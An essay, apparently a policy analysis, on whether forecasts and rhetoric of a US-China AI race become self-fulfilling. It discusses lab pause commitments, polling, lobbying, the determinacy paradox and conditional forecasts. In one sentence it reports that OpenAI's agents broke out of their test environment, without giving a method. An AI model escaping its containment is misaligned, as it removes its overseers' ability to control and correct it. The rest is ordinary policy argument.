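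A few days later, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei couldn't arrange a pause, since all four were powerful and had warned of the danger. The question was partly answered in September, when agreeing in public on a slower pace proved much easier than many people had assumed, but no joint pause followed.

In the online race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later, although this was only marginally significant in their fullest analysis. They didn't record what players expected of each other, so we can't tell whether pessimism led to those first choices.

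*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Secrecy might also make it harder for each side to discover that the other was willing to slow down, and that discovery could end the race.

### Ngo's comparison with von Neumann

Richard Ngo's second criticism of *AI 2040* is that it treats racing as the default and makes restraint look naive. He thinks the word "race" implies that being ahead means winning. He also expects AI to disrupt politics inside both the United States and China well before superintelligence. Republicans fear that AI will be used to censor them, Democrats fear the power of technology entrepreneurs, and Chinese leaders care above all about stability. Ngo sees no strong reason to think that fear of a foreign rival will outweigh these worries. He considers it an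 open question whether the two countries will race, but he thinks the idea of a race has already been self-fulfilling among American AI companies.

Ngo compares the scenario's authors with John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who is said to have favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. He says von Neumann concluded from a simplified game that war was coming, and so made it harder for the superpowers to muddle through. In reality, many obstacles prevented the war he thought inevitable. Some of the evidence for von Neumann's view is second-hand, including what his wife and daughter believed.

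The comparison is a good warning that a clever argument from incentives can be badly wrong. It is weaker evidence that such an argument brings about what it predicts, because von Neumann had access to senior officials and the United States still didn't attack. The superpowers did race to build nuclear weapons, though, and luck may have helped them avoid a war. *AI 2040* is also very different from advice to strike first, since it assumes distrust in order to design a deal that would survive it. Ngo's objection is stronger when applied to the whole AI safety field. If most of the people who warn about AI also say that China will never slow down, officials have few places to hear a different view.

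### Whether talk of a race changes policy

The closest thing to a direct test is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). Researchers randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none. One article urged the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone. The researchers then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if that worsened the race, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

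The article about staying ahead changed opinions very little. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. Everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had first been told that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore couldn't measure the effect of hearing that there is a race, only the effects of different arguments about it.

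*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for AI regulation. The messages weren't about competition with China, so a message about a race might have a different effect.

Surveys suggest that Americans want to lead in AI without giving up safety rules. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of respondents rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10. But according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters in an April 2026 survey chose stricter rules over keeping the lead. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans thought it important for the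 United States to lead in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. These surveys don't show what caused anyone's opinion, but they give little sign that years of talk about a race have turned most voters against regulation.

Officials may be easier to influence, or at least they use the argument more. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators from both parties saying that America must beat China, and argues that fear of falling behind has become a powerful weapon against AI regulation. Lawfare reports that when Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI, he said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

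Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies spread the argument that the US is in an AI race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI".

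That history shows companies making the race argument, but doesn't prove that it changed the result. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The race argument can also support opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while some of Trump's advisers used it to argue for selling American technology as widely as possible.

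A forecast of a race can fulfil itself only if it also affects China. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that us-versus-them language wins support from the American government but gives China a reason to join a risky race. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the opening line of America's AI plan, which declared a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it describes the effect that Ngo fears.

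Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that people who warned of imminent AGI unintentionally made officials like Hegseth want it more. He thinks they expected politicians to respond sensibly to a careful argument. Some officials may have paid more attention to the claim that AGI would be extremely powerful than to the claim that it would be extremely dangerous, but it is hard to separate the effect of these warnings from that of companies advertising the same technology.

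### Who creates political will

Anthropic and Karnofsky both cited the political climate when they defended dropping the company's commitment to pause. One critic responded that Anthropic was treating political will as something it could not influence. He argued that if a leading lab told the public that a pause was possible and desirable, it would help create the political support that Anthropic said was missing.

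This complaint is fair, because officials who know little about AI naturally ask the labs what is practical. Amodei had also warned for years that China must not build powerful AI first. His warnings may have added to the concern about competitiveness that later made a pause look hopeless, although he was arguing for chip controls, and other companies pushed much harder for light regulation.

Karnofsky replied that pausing alone to raise the alarm would, in the politics of early 2026, make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money. He also compared the leader of a race to a player whose offer of a draw is more convincing from a strong position. On this view, a lab gains influence by staying near the front. But the lab has to use that influence at some point, and it can always find a reason to wait until it is stronger.

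Amodei began to use it in September, and the response to his essay suggests that labs can shift political will, at least among themselves. But the same appeal might not have worked in February, before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

An adviser can make the same mistake when using the formula for dividing effort between plans, if they treat the probability of each level of political will as fixed when their advice might change it. Roussel and colleagues describe how these probabilities could improve. They argue that expert statements, government action and public concern have all made uncontrolled AI seem more harmful, which leaves more room for cooperation. But they accept that concern among researchers and voters doesn't necessarily change policy.

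### The determinacy paradox

If advisers can predict what the addressee will do, their advice may be pointless. *Will Free Trade With Political Science Put Normative Economists Out of Work?* (O'Flaherty and Bhagwati, 1993) describes how economists traditionally advised a "puppet government", which carried out whatever they recommended. Later models treated politicians, voters and lobbyists as people with their own interests, and predicted which policy they would settle on. If such a model is complete, an economist who recommends a different policy is wasting her time.

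If a government's choices are already fully determined, advice cannot change them. Jagdish Bhagwati, Richard Brecher and T. N. Srinivasan called this the "determinacy paradox" in 1984. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati compare telling such a government to lower its tariffs with telling dinosaurs to wear overcoats. Similarly, if competition fully determines that a lab will carry on, it is useless to tell the lab either to pause or to carry on. The paradox is therefore as much a problem for pessimistic advisers as for hopeful ones.

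The paradox is much weaker if there are several fixed points. In the labs example, incentives are compatible with both 10% and 80% cooperation, so something else has to determine which one occurs, and that might be advice. People also make mistakes about their own interests. A minister who wants to protect jobs may not know that a tariff will destroy more of them than it saves, and a chief executive may not know that two rivals would welcome a pause.

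An adviser can also direct the advice to someone else. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. A forecast that the United States won't slow down first is then a reason to talk to people in Beijing, if anyone there will listen.

If a perfect forecast already includes the effect of the advice, that gives the adviser no reason to keep quiet, just as a forecast that a patient will recover after an operation gives the surgeon no reason to cancel it.

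### Advice that shifts power

Advice can also make a forecast come true when nobody has read the forecast. In *Economics versus Politics* (2013), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that economists often recommend removing a market failure without asking who will gain political power as a result. Trade unions, for example, can push wages above the competitive level, so an economist might recommend weakening them. But unions have also supported democracy and stood up to powerful employers, and without them politics may produce policies that do more harm than the high wages did.

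Acemoglu and Robinson also give the example of Russia in the 1990s. Reformers privatised state companies quickly, partly so that no later government could reverse the change. A few men became enormously rich and influential, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the resulting inequality and resentment helped lead to authoritarian rule. They want advisers to consider a policy's political effects, especially when it would strengthen people who are already dominant, but they don't conclude that economists should leave market failures alone.

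Advice based on a forecast of an AI race can help make the forecast come true. Suppose an adviser expects the race to continue and recommends government contracts, cheap energy and light regulation for the leading American labs. The labs and their investors grow richer and spend some of the money on politics. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a campaign group launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. If such groups defeat the rules that could have slowed the race, the forecast will look accurate partly because of the advice based on it.

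The side with more money doesn't always win, and the Congress elected in November 2026 may be more willing to regulate than the last one. Advice to slow down can also shift power. A licensing system might protect the largest labs from new competitors, and a government that can stop a training run can also use that power to punish companies it dislikes. Advisers on both sides should therefore ask what the people they strengthen are likely to do next.

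### Rewarding refusal

An adviser who plans around someone's refusal may also make refusing more attractive. Suppose a government wants five labs to admit inspectors. Four would agree without payment, but the fifth is predicted to refuse unless it receives $100 million, so paying it looks sensible. But if the labs learn that the government pays any lab it expects to refuse, all five have a reason to refuse, and the bill could reach $500 million.

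The problem can arise without payment. A careful lab that expects a careless rival to neglect safety research might do extra research and give the rival the results. It could be good advice to do this, since a disaster at the rival would harm everyone. But sharing the results also lets the rival spend its own money on building more capable models, and gives other labs a reason to appear careless.

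Labs and governments can notice how others respond to them, so accommodating an expected refusal to cooperate may encourage it, whereas a farmer who digs a well because he expects a drought doesn't make drought more likely. An adviser therefore has to ask whether the refusal would continue if it stopped bringing benefits. If a lab refuses because its leaders sincerely think the danger is small, sharing safety research with it probably won't make them more stubborn. If it is holding out for a better offer, the government could announce the same terms for everyone in advance, or offer help only to labs that admit inspectors. But a government that refuses to reward one holdout may have to live with a dangerous lab that it could have won over with a better offer.

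### What an adviser can publish

Most advisers needn't worry much that a single forecast will change what labs do. The labs in the earlier example cooperate only if they think cooperation is at least 50% likely. Suppose they currently put it at 20%, and an adviser publishes a forecast of 80%. If they give that forecast a weight of 5% against everything else they know, their estimate rises to 23%, which is still too low for them to cooperate. They would have to give the forecast a weight of at least 50% to reach the threshold.

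A forecast needs less influence to change behaviour when expectations are already close to the threshold. If the labs already expected 48%, the same forecast would need a weight of only about 6%. Some forecasts also reach a huge audience. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* recalls that Citrini Research's fictional account of mass unemployment caused stocks to dip. Many forecasts that each have little influence can also add up, particularly if advisers copy one another's pessimism.

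Publishing a hopeful number whatever the evidence can do harm, because people may act on it. In the earlier example of the careful lab, an adviser who claimed that rivals were 80% likely to follow a pause would make pausing appear to carry an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 15% from carrying on. If rivals were in fact only 10% likely to follow, pausing would carry an 18.5% risk. When the forecast failed, labs would also trust the adviser less, and might ignore the next forecast even if it was right. If either of two forecasts would come true once published, publishing the higher one is more defensible, but the adviser would need good evidence that the labs would react that way.

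A better option is to publish the forecast together with what would change it. The adviser could say that labs have a 10% chance of cooperating while each expects the others to carry on, and an 80% chance if each expects the others to stop, rather than giving only the 10% figure. Both estimates can be correct whatever people currently expect. Readers can also see from them what to work on. Verification can give each lab a reason to expect restraint from the others, and a conditional commitment protects a lab from being the only one to stop, much as deposit insurance protects a bank's customers if others withdraw their money.

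Kokotajlo does something similar when he says that China would probably refuse a deal today, then names the incidents and chip shortages that might change its leaders' minds. The numbers are hard to find. A neutral organisation could ask each lab privately what it would do if two, three or four others paused, and publish only the totals. Labs might exaggerate their willingness, since their answers wouldn't bind them, and their lawyers might object. Journalists may also quote the 10% without its condition, so an adviser should put both in the same sentence.
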